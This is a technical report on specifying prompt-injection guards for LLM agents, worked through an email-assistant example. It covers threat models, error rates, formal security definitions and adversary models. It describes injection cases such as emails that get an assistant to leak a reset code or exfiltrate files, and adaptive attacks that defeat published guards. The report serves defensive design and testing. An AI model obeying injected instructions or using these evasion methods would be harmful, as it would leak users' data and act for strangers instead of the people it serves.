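# Specifying a prompt-injection guard: threat model, error costs and the form of the guarantee

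## What a prompt-injection guard is and what its specification must say

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting one word fragment (a "token") after another. Someone without authority over the software writes text that makes the model act on their instructions. A prompt-injection guard is any runtime component meant to prevent or limit this, whether it inspects the model's input, its output or the actions it requests. The problem surfaced in 2022, when developers were already building products on OpenAI's GPT-3, and it became more serious once models could read email, browse the web and run code. No complete defense exists. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, will probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). Whoever builds or buys a guard therefore has to state which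 part of the problem it must handle, and how well.

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions. The example throughout this report is a company's email assistant that reads 50,000 external emails a day, can search the company's internal documents and can send mail. We assume that 1 email in 10,000 is an attack, or five a day. These are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not measurements.

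Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer this morning's questions about delivery dates. The developer has already written a system prompt, the standing instructions for the assistant. The software puts the system prompt and the employee's request into the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces anything. The model then outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its parameters. Here, the first call is a search of the inbox. Ordinary software runs the search and appends the emails it finds to the context. With this longer context, the model outputs another call, perhaps a search for the delivery schedule, and later one that sends the reply.

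*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into six steps and attributes its fragility to the agent holding all its inputs in a single context memory, whereas a conventional program can keep them in separate channels. The external emails carry no authority, but they sit in the same text as the system prompt and the employee's request, which do. Internal documents fall in between, because most are the company's own but some, such as a supplier's attachment saved to a shared folder, contain outside text. Untrusted content is anything the model reads that an adversary may have written.

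Developers use special markers to label the system prompt, the user's request and tool output, but the model has only learned to respond to these labels, and nothing enforces them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activations to measure which role a passage registers as. Text that sounded like a user's request registered as user text even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

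SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in software that uses databases, but it has a clean fix. An attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and careless software pastes them into a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent fix is available for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. He advises treating the model as a component that attackers can always confuse, and designing for the remaining risk.

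### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

On 12 September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a piece of text, instead obeyed a command inside it. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) traced the fault to developers joining their own instructions and a stranger's words into one string. He hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying that this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of large language models.

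In those early cases the attacker typed into the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker with no direct access can plant instructions in web pages or emails that an application later retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems. In one scenario they sketched, a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and emails it out. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a real flaw of this kind from two years later, in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot exfiltrate files.

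An injection is indirect when it arrives in content the system reads, and direct when someone types or pastes it into the user's turn. The person pasting may be innocent. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a user copies a website snippet containing the attacker's instructions and pastes it into ChatGPT.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user is the adversary and tries to get around the model's own safeguards, for instance to have it explain how to make a weapon. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker in prompt injection as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms, and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) he added that developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking ignore it, because an embarrassing answer looks like the model vendor's problem.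 The literature also mixes the terms. Wang and colleagues define direct injection as malicious user input, so a benchmark score for "direct injection" may come partly or wholly from attacks by users. Such a score is nearly irrelevant to the email assistant, because its attackers are strangers who send mail, not the employees who use it.

### Where a guard can sit

There are four places for a guard along the path from incoming email to outgoing action.

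1. A filter on incoming text examines each email before it enters the context, and removes or holds back what looks like an injected instruction.
2. Training of the model itself adjusts the model so that it more often follows the system prompt and the user, and ignores commands in the content it reads.
3. A monitor on tool calls stands between the model and its tools and checks each requested action against a policy or against the user's task.
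4. A filter on output checks the finished text before anyone receives it, for example for passwords or for links that would carry data to an outside server.

Training belongs in the list because the behaviour it produces operates at run time, even though training itself happens before deployment. Many developers also write warnings into the system prompt or put delimiters around untrusted text. These measures work only to the extent that the model responds to them as intended, which depends on its training.

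A guard's position affects what it can observe. An incoming filter checks the email before the agent acts on it, so it can't inspect the resulting action. A tool-call monitor can inspect that action, such as a message to an unfamiliar address, but may have no way to tell whether the employee wanted it sent. Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 18 cover defences that act on the text going in or out (including prompt wording), 7 cover defences that act on the model, and 16 cover defences that act on the agent's actions.

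### Misses, false alarms and utility

A false negative, or miss, is an attack that the guard lets through. A false positive, or false alarm, is legitimate content or a legitimate action that the guard blocks or delays. False alarms matter for the email assistant because business mail consists largely of requests. A supplier's instruction to "please send the signed contract to our new office" may be nearly identical to an attacker's. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Such attacks may contain no odd-looking string for a filter to find.

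A miss doesn't always do damage, because the model may ignore an injected command that the filter overlooked, or a monitor may stop the resulting action. Researchers therefore also measure outcomes, using the attack success rate. At k attempts, this is the share of attack scenarios in which at least one of k tries causes the security event, the precisely described outcome that the guard exists to prevent. If 5 of 100 scenarios end in the event on the first try and 20 do within ten tries, the attack success rate is 5% at one attempt and 20% at ten. The guard and the attacks are the same in both cases, so a rate is hard to interpret without its k.

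The specification must also define a successful attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants one particular tool call unrelated to the user's task. They count an attack as successful only if the model names the right tool and fills in its parameters almost exactly. An agent that called the right tool but used a different address from the one the attacker wanted would therefore count as resistant. This rule is reasonable for studying whether models obey injected commands, but less so for a company, because its documents could still be sent to the wrong address.

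Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes with the guard in place. A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee high utility, because a guard could deliver every email but stop the model from acting on anything the emails contain. The assistant would then fail when an employee asked it to follow the return procedure in a supplier's message. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and argue that the usual benchmarks mostly leave them out, which makes guards that suppress outside content look better than they are. They tested eight defences with such tasks included, and none combined trustworthiness, utility and low latency. Some needed up to three times the baseline computation.

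### Why "detects 99% of prompt injections" is not a specification

Vendors often describe a guard by a single percentage, but nobody could check whether a guard meets a claim such as "detects 99% of prompt injections". This problem is deeper than the one Willison raises about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He objects that 95% is a failing grade in web security, which is fair, but he accepts the number as given.

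The claim doesn't specify which event it covers. Detecting an injection might mean flagging a suspicious email, or it might mean that no document left the company. The choice of event changes the measured success rate in an experiment by Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, such as an access token, into a chatbot's system prompt and let an automated attacker try to extract them. Their scoring adds 0.30 for each secret that appears in a reply, 0.10 for the chatbot's persona name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt. Any score above zero counts as a leak. With every guard except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, but the highest score among them was 0.10, less than the score for a single secret. The attack success rate in that run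 was therefore about 0.5% if the event is any part of the system prompt getting out, and zero if it is a secret getting out word for word.

A vendor index reported by the French technology site Clubic in October 2026 has the same weakness. The security firm Lakera sent about 3,000 malicious requests to each of 128 models and counted how often a model departed from its instructions, revealed them or leaked sensitive data. The best model failed in 8.3% of cases and the worst in 62%. Because these figures combine all three kinds of failure, a buyer who cares only about leaked data can't work out how often a model leaks it.

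The 99% figure also leaves the attacker unspecified. In OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, as summarised in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks from the company's automated attack generator succeeded, but attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often. An email assistant faces attacks through external content, so the higher rates are the relevant ones. The 99% figure also doesn't show whether the guard was tested against a fixed list of old attacks or an attacker who studies the guard and revises. This matters because adaptive attackers have broken published defences that had looked close to perfect.

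The false-alarm rate is also missing. A filter that blocks every email detects 100% of attacks. At the example company, a filter that wrongly stops 1% of legitimate mail would hold up about 500 legitimate messages a day and catch at most five attacks.

Finally, the claim comes with no conditions. It could be the result of one past test on one model, or a promise about future mail. A reader can't tell which tools the agent had, what it could read, or whether the figure would hold for a different model. The reader also can't tell whether the remaining 1% is a small chance of failure on every attack or one kind of attack that always works. In the second case, the 99% figure doesn't apply to an attacker who finds that kind of attack.

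Each gap corresponds to a blank that a specification has to fill:

- the security event that the guard must prevent;
- the adversary, meaning what the attacker controls, knows, observes and can spend;
- the tolerable errors, as limits on missed attacks and on false alarms, with the utility that must remain;
- the form of the guarantee, either a rule without exceptions or a probability, together with the conditions under which it holds.

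The blanks constrain one another. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks when they switched on the output filter, which uses ordinary program code to compare each reply with the protected text. They conclude that security boundaries belong in application code. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells testing for such safeguards. The result is strong for the event they measured, but the filter and the scoring both look for literal strings, so a secret in an altered spelling could pass the filter without being counted as a leak. A few lines of code can support a rule without exceptions that no reply contains the token verbatim, but string matching can't guarantee that no reply helps an attacker reconstruct the token, which is closer to what the company deploying the guard wants.

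## Naming the event the guard must prevent

The security event could be as simple as an instruction appearing in an email, or as demanding as an outsider learning anything from the company's replies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) contains two small cases that help compare these options.

In Meeting Reply, Alice has authorised her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker sends an email that isn't a meeting request but contains the instruction "send your calendar". The assistant follows the instruction and sends the attacker her calendar. The attacker would also have received it by asking for a meeting.

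In Reset Code, the assistant also has access to a private reset code from another task. The attacker's email asks for the code as well, and the assistant sends it. No genuine meeting request would have led the assistant to send the code.

Alice loses little in Meeting Reply because she already shared her calendar with anyone who asked, but Reset Code is a serious breach. A definition of the event that treats the two alike will probably cause trouble later, although a company that doesn't want its assistant to obey strangers at all may want to count both.

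### Text, behaviour and results

The simplest candidate is the presence of injected text, where the event occurs whenever untrusted content contains an instruction aimed at the model. This includes both of Alice's cases, as well as an attack that the model ignores and a newsletter that quotes an attack as a warning. The text alone may not show that the event has occurred, because whether a sentence works as an instruction depends on the model reading it. Dongol represents this dependence with a parser, a function that maps content to the tool call the model would make in response, and lets the attacker choose the parser. In the worst case, any string can act as an instruction, including one that no filter would recognise.

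One can instead ask whether the injection changed the model's behaviour. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, make this precise for a method of training models to resist injection. Write $x_{\text{clean}}$ for an input without an injection, $x_{\text{inj}}$ for the same input with one, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs given $x$. They imagine an ideal model, the oracle, that meets two requirements. It responds to an injected input as if the injection weren't there, so $\pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$. On clean inputs it behaves exactly like the undefended model, so that it loses no utility. Together these give

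$$\pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Chen and colleagues can compute the right-hand side during training because they insert the injections themselves and still have the clean inputs. A deployed guard has no clean input to compare with. The attacker's email arrives with the injection already in it, and if the whole email is an attack, it isn't obvious what "the same input without the injection" means.

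If any departure from this equation is the security event, both of Alice's cases count, since the assistant would have sent nothing without the injected line. This definition covers sabotage and distorted summaries as well as leaks, but it also covers harmless changes. An assistant that tells Alice "this email contains a suspicious instruction" is behaving well, yet its output differs from the clean case. The definition also misses some harmful behaviour, because it treats whatever the undefended model does on clean input as correct. An assistant that sends the reset code to everyone, whether or not it is under attack, satisfies the equation.

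Chen and colleagues use a narrower event, counting an attack as successful if the model completes the task in the injected instruction. With 800 attempts per task on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, attacks succeeded against their model in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier model of this type. Those rates don't measure how close the model comes to the oracle, because an injection could alter an answer without completing the attacker's task.

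Agent benchmarks usually define the event as a predicate, a yes-or-no test, on the tool calls or on the state the agent leaves behind. Kurakin and colleagues' test for a nearly exact tool call is one such predicate. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) sets its predicates inside security games. A security game, an idea from cryptography, is a fixed procedure in which an adversary with stated powers wins if a stated condition holds. In the paper's three games, the adversary controls a document, a retrieved record or a tool's output. It wins if the model emits an override marker, reveals another customer's secret, or selects an action that the policy forbids.

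Alpay and Alpay also compare each attack with a harmless control. Let $O$ be the adversary's content, $O_0$ harmless content, $Y$ the agent's output, and $\mathsf{Bad}$ the predicate. A leakage function $L$ picks out the information that the agent may legitimately use. The agent is secure up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\big|\Pr[\mathsf{Bad}(Y)=1 \mid O] - \Pr[\mathsf{Bad}(Y)=1 \mid O_0]\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } L(O)=L(O_0).$$

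The subtraction removes failures that would have happened anyway. In Alpay and Alpay's experiments, $\mathsf{Bad}$ tests for exact marker strings. Finding a marker proves a violation, but finding none proves little, as they state. The string matching that Deep and colleagues used has the same limit.

When a predicate defines the event, the verdict on Alice's cases depends on which predicate the author wrote. "A message to an outsider contains the reset code" is false for Meeting Reply and true for Reset Code, while "The assistant sent something that the user's task did not call for" is true for both.

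### What the attacker can learn

Noninterference avoids string matching by asking whether the attacker's view depends on the secrets. Let $\mathrm{Obs}(a,s)$ be everything the attacker sees when they send content $a$ and the secrets have the value $s$. Noninterference requires

$$\mathrm{Obs}(a,s_1)=\mathrm{Obs}(a,s_2) \quad \text{for all } a, s_1, s_2.$$

The requirement is that changing Alice's reset code must not change anything the attacker receives, which rules out paraphrases, encodings and hints of the code. An assistant that opened its reply with "Hello" for one code and "Hi" for another would violate it. Alice's assistant also violates it on a day without any attack, because a reply containing her calendar depends on her calendar. Both of her cases are therefore violations, and Dongol considers the requirement too strong for a useful agent.

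The classical repair is declassification, in which somebody writes down what the system may release. Let $\delta(s)$ be the releasable part of the secrets. The requirement becomes

$$\mathrm{Obs}(a,s_1)=\mathrm{Obs}(a,s_2) \quad \text{whenever } \delta(s_1)=\delta(s_2).$$

If $\delta$ returns Alice's calendar, Meeting Reply is allowed. Reset Code is a violation, because two runs with the same calendar and different codes send the attacker different messages. The weak point is the policy, which somebody has to write for every task. If it omits the delivery schedule, honest answers about delivery dates become violations. If it releases everything in the mailbox and the reset code is in an old email, leaking the code is allowed. The policy also limits what may leave, but not who may cause it to leave. A stricter variant, robust declassification, forbids the attacker from influencing the release.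 Unless the designer explicitly endorses the test for what counts as a meeting request, Alice's assistant violates this variant even when it works as planned, because any stranger can trigger a release by asking for a meeting.

Dongol proposes relative security, which replaces the written policy with a reference agent. The reference agent carries out the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. A pair of secrets $(s_1,s_2)$ is distinguishable through an agent if some attacker content $a$ makes $\mathrm{Obs}(a,s_1)\neq\mathrm{Obs}(a,s_2)$. Leaving aside some conditions on the starting state, an agent is relatively secure if every pair distinguishable through it is also distinguishable through the reference agent. The concept comes from research on processor flaws such as Spectre, where the question was whether a processor that runs ahead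 of its program leaks more than one that executes the program in order.

Meeting Reply is acceptable because the attacker may send the reference agent a different email from the one that carried the injection. A genuine meeting request would also have revealed the two calendars that the injection reveals. No email would do the same for two reset codes, so Reset Code fails.

Relative security can be too permissive, as Dongol shows with an example. Suppose a customer can email a code to an assistant, which replies whether it is right. One guess reveals very little, but an injection then makes the assistant send the whole code. This full disclosure still counts as relatively secure because, for any two codes, a customer who happened to guess one of them could have told them apart through the reference agent. Dongol also defines a uniform version, which the disclosure fails because the reference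 agent's input has to be chosen without knowing the secrets. A company whose system checks PINs or passwords needs the uniform version.

Relative security covers only leaks, so it does not rule out an injection that makes the email assistant delete mail or accept a contract. It also requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. The email assistant chooses each tool call as it goes, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. The company can redesign the assistant around a fixed plan, or it can write the release policy after all. A fixed plan would also let it combine the two approaches. Dongol proves that if the reference agent discloses at most $\delta$ and the real agent is relatively secure, the real agent also discloses at most $\delta$, so the company only has to check its policy against the plan as it runs without attacks.

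Dongol gives the table's verdicts for noninterference, for release policies and for relative security. The other verdicts follow from the definitions.

| Security event | Meeting Reply | Reset Code | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text is present | Violation | Violation | Counts attacks that the model ignores |
| Output distribution differs from the clean case | Violation | Violation | Counts harmless changes, such as a warning to the user |
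| Predicate: the reset code is in an outgoing message | No violation | Violation | Misses the code in altered form |
| Noninterference fails | Violation | Violation | Counts disclosures that the user wants |
| Noninterference fails beyond a release policy that covers the calendar | No violation | Violation | Inherits every mistake in the policy |
| Relative security fails | No violation | Violation | Misses harmful actions that leak nothing |

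The verdict on Meeting Reply under relative security applies to the injection "send your calendar", not to every email an attacker might write to the same assistant.

### What a runtime monitor can enforce

A company can choose a sensible event that no guard can check for while the system is running. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a system execute. Basin et al. (2012) summarise his result as saying that only safety properties can be enforced this way. A safety property forbids some bad thing, and any run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the violation. The monitor has to recognise that point from the current run alone. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give "don't send a message after reading file F" as an enforceable policy. One of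 the unenforceable policies they list is the requirement that one value not be correlated with another.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out the corresponding result for agents. The guard is a gate that allows or blocks each tool call before it executes, because nobody can unsend an email or reverse a payment. Ray requires the gate to stop every violation and never interfere with a run that complies. Such a gate can enforce only safety properties, and only those for which it can track the relevant history. For example, it can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because when the agent requests the payment, the gate has no way to determine whether a confirmation will follow. Allowing the payment may lead to a violation, and blocking it may interfere with a run that would have complied.

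The monitor can't check noninterference either, but for a different reason: noninterference compares two runs. If the assistant writes "Tuesday works" to an outsider, whether that is a leak depends on whether it would have written the same thing with a different calendar, and the monitor sees only the run with the actual calendar. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) calls such requirements hyperproperties, because they concern sets of runs and can't be judged from a single run. Relative security and requirements with a release policy are also hyperproperties.

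A monitor can still guarantee noninterference by enforcing a stricter rule that refers to only one run. If the assistant sends outsiders nothing after opening a secret document, its messages to them can't depend on the document's contents. The rule also blocks harmless messages such as "Thank you, we have received your invoice". Dongol's version withdraws the relevant tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, which prevents injected leaks under assumptions that any guarantee must state.

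A rule against sending private values may still let private information leak. In one of Dongol's agents, the monitor blocks any message that carries a private value. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the attacker's email along with the user's private notes and returns an answer. The plan then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on that answer. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes. The monitor allows both digits because neither is private, and the rule doesn't cover the choice between them, so the attacker learns one bit about the notes.

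Some guards approximate the comparison by running the model more than once. Dongol describes AttriGuard, which replays the agent with a weakened version of the outside content and blocks any tool call that does not recur. The replay gives evidence about what caused one call, but it does not bound what the attacker can learn. The comparison is easier to make before deployment, when a tester can change the secrets and run everything again. A specification can therefore give the tester a requirement on pairs of runs and give the guard a stricter rule on single runs.

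### Integrity, availability and misleading text

Security engineers usually sort harms into confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone causes wrong actions or wrong data) and availability (the system stops serving its users). Noninterference and relative security, as defined here, cover only confidentiality.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, put all three into one security game. A predicate $\phi(\text{prompt}, \text{context}, \text{result})$ is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and the adversary wins by making it false. Because the system sometimes fails without any help, they measure the adversary's advantage as

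$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{adversary wins}] - (1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the system satisfies $\phi$ when nobody attacks it. If an assistant gives bad results 4% of the time on its own and an attacker can raise that to 10%, the advantage is 6 percentage points. The game is general because $\phi$ contains everything anyone could care about, and Villa and colleagues say plainly that nobody can implement it. However, they allow $\phi$ to be a conjunction of smaller predicates. A specification author can work with that by replacing $\phi$ with several narrow events that a program can check, and accepting that the list will have gaps.

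Integrity events are often the easiest to write because they concern actions that appear in a log. In Ray's example, an assistant handles email and payments under a policy that caps the daily total transferred to each recipient. The gate tracks that total and refuses any transfer that would push it over the cap, whether the request came from an injection, a planning error or a typo.

Availability is harder to define as an event the guard must prevent. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply and the monitor allows the assistant one message in return. An injected message sends private data to the attacker and uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's own reply. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" isn't a safety property, because an answer could always come later. Adding a deadline makes a violation detectable in a single run, but a gate can only withhold actions,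 so it can't produce the missing answer. In practice the company would measure availability as a rate and make another part of the system responsible for fixing failures.

The remaining harms consist only of text. Suppose an injected passage makes the assistant tell an employee that an invoice is due today when the email gives a date next month. There is no tool call to inspect, and the attacker receives nothing, so an agent that does this can still be relatively secure. Villa and colleagues would classify it as an integrity failure, since they count wrong answers as harm. An employee can also be misled without any injection, if a fraudster writes that a supplier has a new bank account and the assistant summarises the email accurately. The oracle condition from SecPO is the natural way to define the event for the distorted summary, because it compares the summary with what the assistant would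 have written without the injected passage. A tester can check that by preparing each email in two versions. When the assistant accurately summarises a lie, it has done what it was told, so the protection has to apply when someone acts on the text, for instance through a rule that staff confirm new bank details by phone.

### Writing the event as a testable predicate

The following steps turn a worry into something a program can evaluate. In the email assistant example, the worry is that company information reaches the wrong people.

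1. Describe the loss without mentioning injection. For the assistant: an outsider receives company information that they are not entitled to. If the event were "the model obeyed an injected instruction and leaked a document", someone would have to establish after each leak which sentence the model had obeyed.

2. Decide what the log records. The assistant's log needs every email and document that enters the context, every outgoing message with its recipients, text and attachments, every approval by an employee, and every point at which the software clears the context. Anything that the assistant keeps in memory between tasks counts as opened at the start. Otherwise a reset code in memory would never show up as something the assistant had read.

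3. Write the release policy as data. Each document gets a list of the outside addresses that may receive its contents. An email's list contains its sender and its original recipients, because one customer's mail is also confidential from another customer. If the company wants to share calendars as Alice does, the calendar's list is "anyone".

4. Replace words that require judgement. One of Ray's policies forbids sending personal data to unapproved recipients, and Ray points out that only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal data. The payment cap needs no such judge. For the assistant, "confidential" becomes "the recipient is not on the document's list", which a program can look up.

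5. State the predicate for one run. The event occurs if the assistant sends a message to an outside address after opening a document whose list does not include that address, with no clearing of the context in between, and no employee has approved that exact message. The word "exact" matters: Dongol shows that if the approval covers the tool and not the particular message, an injection can use it for a message of its own.

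6. Try the predicate on runs with known verdicts. Meeting Reply gives false, because anyone may have the calendar. Reset Code gives true as soon as the assistant sends an outsider any message after reading the code, whether or not the code is in it. An assistant that never sends anything also gives false, which is a reminder that this predicate needs a utility requirement next to it.

The trial runs should include ordinary work, because the predicate forbids some of it. When an employee asks the assistant to answer this morning's questions about delivery dates, it reads emails from many customers into one context, so its first reply violates the predicate. The delivery schedule causes the same problem, because it lists every customer's orders. The company can relax the rule and accept that one customer's details may end up in another's reply, or it can change the assistant so that it handles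 each email in a fresh context and looks up only that customer's orders. The second option is more work, but it leaves no other customer's information in the context for an injection to steal.

The tester can then use noninterference to look for holes in the rule. They run the assistant twice with the same emails, requests, releasable information and random seed, but with different contents in the unreleased documents, and compare what outsiders receive, leaving out messages that an employee approved. A model's wording can shift with any change in its context, but under this rule no unreleased document should be in the context when the assistant writes to an outsider, so any difference is worth investigating. The search tool might cause one if its ranking of results depends on documents that the assistant never opens. The comparison should include the number of messages as well as their text.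 Dongol's basic attacker model only compares runs in which the same number of messages arrive, and Dongol notes that a real recipient would notice a missing one.

The company's other worries need predicates of their own:

| Loss | Event | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes to someone it shouldn't | A message goes to an address that is neither the sender of the email in question nor one that the employee typed | The guard, before sending |
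| A customer gets a false delivery date | A date in a reply differs from the schedule entry for that order | The guard, if replies have a fixed field for the date |
| Customers get no answer | Adding attack emails to the inbox lowers the share of genuine emails answered within four hours by more than an agreed amount | The tester |
| An employee reads a distorted summary | The amount, due date or account number in the summary changes when the tester adds an injected passage to the email | The tester, using paired emails |

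The predicate for false delivery dates works only if the developers give dates their own field. If the assistant writes dates in free text, the developers again need a fallible judge to decide whether "early next week" matches the schedule.

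## Describing the adversary

The predicates for the email assistant define what must not happen, but whether a guard prevents it depends on the attacker. A fraudster who sends one email and gives up is much easier to stop than a team that has its own copy of the guard and tests thousands of variants against it. The adversary model specifies which of these attackers the guard has to withstand. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) states its adversary model explicitly because disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the adversary.

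### Where the attacker can write

A specification can describe the adversary by listing everything the model reads and who can put text there. Narisetty and colleagues count web pages, retrieved documents, tool results, files, email, the output of other agents and stored memory as untrusted, and they give the attacker access to at least one of these channels. Memory and other agents belong on the list because they pass text along. If the assistant saves a note after reading a malicious email, the note may carry the attacker's instruction into a task the following week.

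Whether to trust tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and which parameters it takes, is a separate decision. The company's own developers write them for the email assistant, so an outsider can't change them. A company that connects its agent to other firms' tools should treat those tools' descriptions as untrusted or review them before use. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) set similar limits on an attack-writing model that they trained at OpenAI. It may replace one search result, but it can't alter the search tool or a user's file of standing instructions for a coding agent.

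*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises tests that let the attacker rewrite anything in the agent's environment for overstating what real attackers can do. In tests for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan was stricter and allowed an injection site only if arbitrary malicious actors could reasonably reach it. This criterion allows injections in the body of an email but not in the delivery schedule in the company's database.

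The number of places the attacker can write to also matters. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), an indirect attacker edits a single surface. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also describes attacks whose parts arrive in several inputs, which the agent combines while doing its task. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker inject several times during one task, revising each injection after seeing how the agent responded to the last. For an inbox, a limit of one email would be artificial, because anyone can send two, and a filter that inspects each email separately could pass both halves of an attack.

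### Who assigns the trust labels

Many guards attach a trust label to each piece of text to record whether its source may give instructions. Narisetty and colleagues label the system prompt and the user's direct input as trusted and everything else as untrusted. Such a guard can be no more reliable than its labels, so they regard the assignment of provenance, the record of where text came from, as the approach's trusted base. They found it under-specified in every system they surveyed. In FIDES, a guard that tracks labels through an agent's work, text defaults to trusted if its label is forgotten. A specification should require unlabelled text to default to untrusted.

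*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) assumes that the application already knows where each passage came from, since the application put the passages together. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the assistant's software can record that a passage came from an email, but the sender may not have written it. *The Devil is in the Context* describes a system that treats emails from internal senders as trusted, and warns that this designation neither makes the content benign nor authorises every instruction in it. When an employee forwards a customer's complaint to a colleague, the sender is internal but the customer wrote the text, so the label has to identify the text's author as well as its sender.

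Labels also fail if the model infers them from what it reads. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports attacks in which a stranger's comment on a software project appeared to come from one of its maintainers. The coding agents asked the user for approval before running the attacker's command, but they cited the same false origin as justification, so the user was likely to agree. The email assistant should keep the origin in a field that email text can't write to, and an approval screen should display that field instead of the model's account of it.

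The hardest case is hostile text that an employee pastes into a request, because it is then labelled as the user's own words, as Willison pointed out. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested whether models can find the boundary between pasted text and the user's words. They gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a casual comment by the user followed the pasted text, and counted how often the comment ended up inside the edited text. When only a line break separated the two, this happened in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model. A blank line gave no significant improvement in any model. Markers around the pasted text helped in 19 of the 20, reducing the rate from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These aren't attack rates, because there was no attacker and the models mistook the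 user's words for pasted text, whereas an attack needs the opposite mistake. They are still a good reason not to rely on the model to find the boundary.

The interface can instead record which text was pasted. Since September 2026, the VS Code chat box for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has marked pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks. Panthi and colleagues note that such a threshold would leave a third of their examples unmarked. Short pastes matter here because one of the assistant's predicates allows messages to any address "that the employee typed". If an employee pastes a stranger's short note containing an address, the paste goes unmarked and the address looks typed. The company's interface should therefore log every paste and ask for confirmation when an address appears only in pasted text.

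### What the attacker knows

Cryptographers follow a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Papers on prompt injection apply this to very different degrees:

- *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents the replay guard described earlier, includes an attacker with no such knowledge and calls this attacker realistic.
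- *MINE* (2026) lets the attacker know the system's architecture but not the guard's parameters.
- *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) hands over the guard's source code, its detection thresholds and its published test results.
- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, come closest to Kerckhoffs, since their attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials.
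- *RedVisor* (2026) gives away all the model's parameters, including the guard's, so the attacker can compute which changes to the text would help.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports how much secrecy protected one guard, MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. An automated attack given full details of this method found injections that had a different effect in the second run, and succeeded in 95% of cases. Without any information about MELON, the attack still succeeded in 76% of cases, so secrecy helped, but not nearly enough to rely on.

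A useful test for a secret is whether the company could replace it after a leak. The company can change a password within minutes, but not the design of a guard. An attacker can also estimate a detection threshold by sending emails on either side of it.

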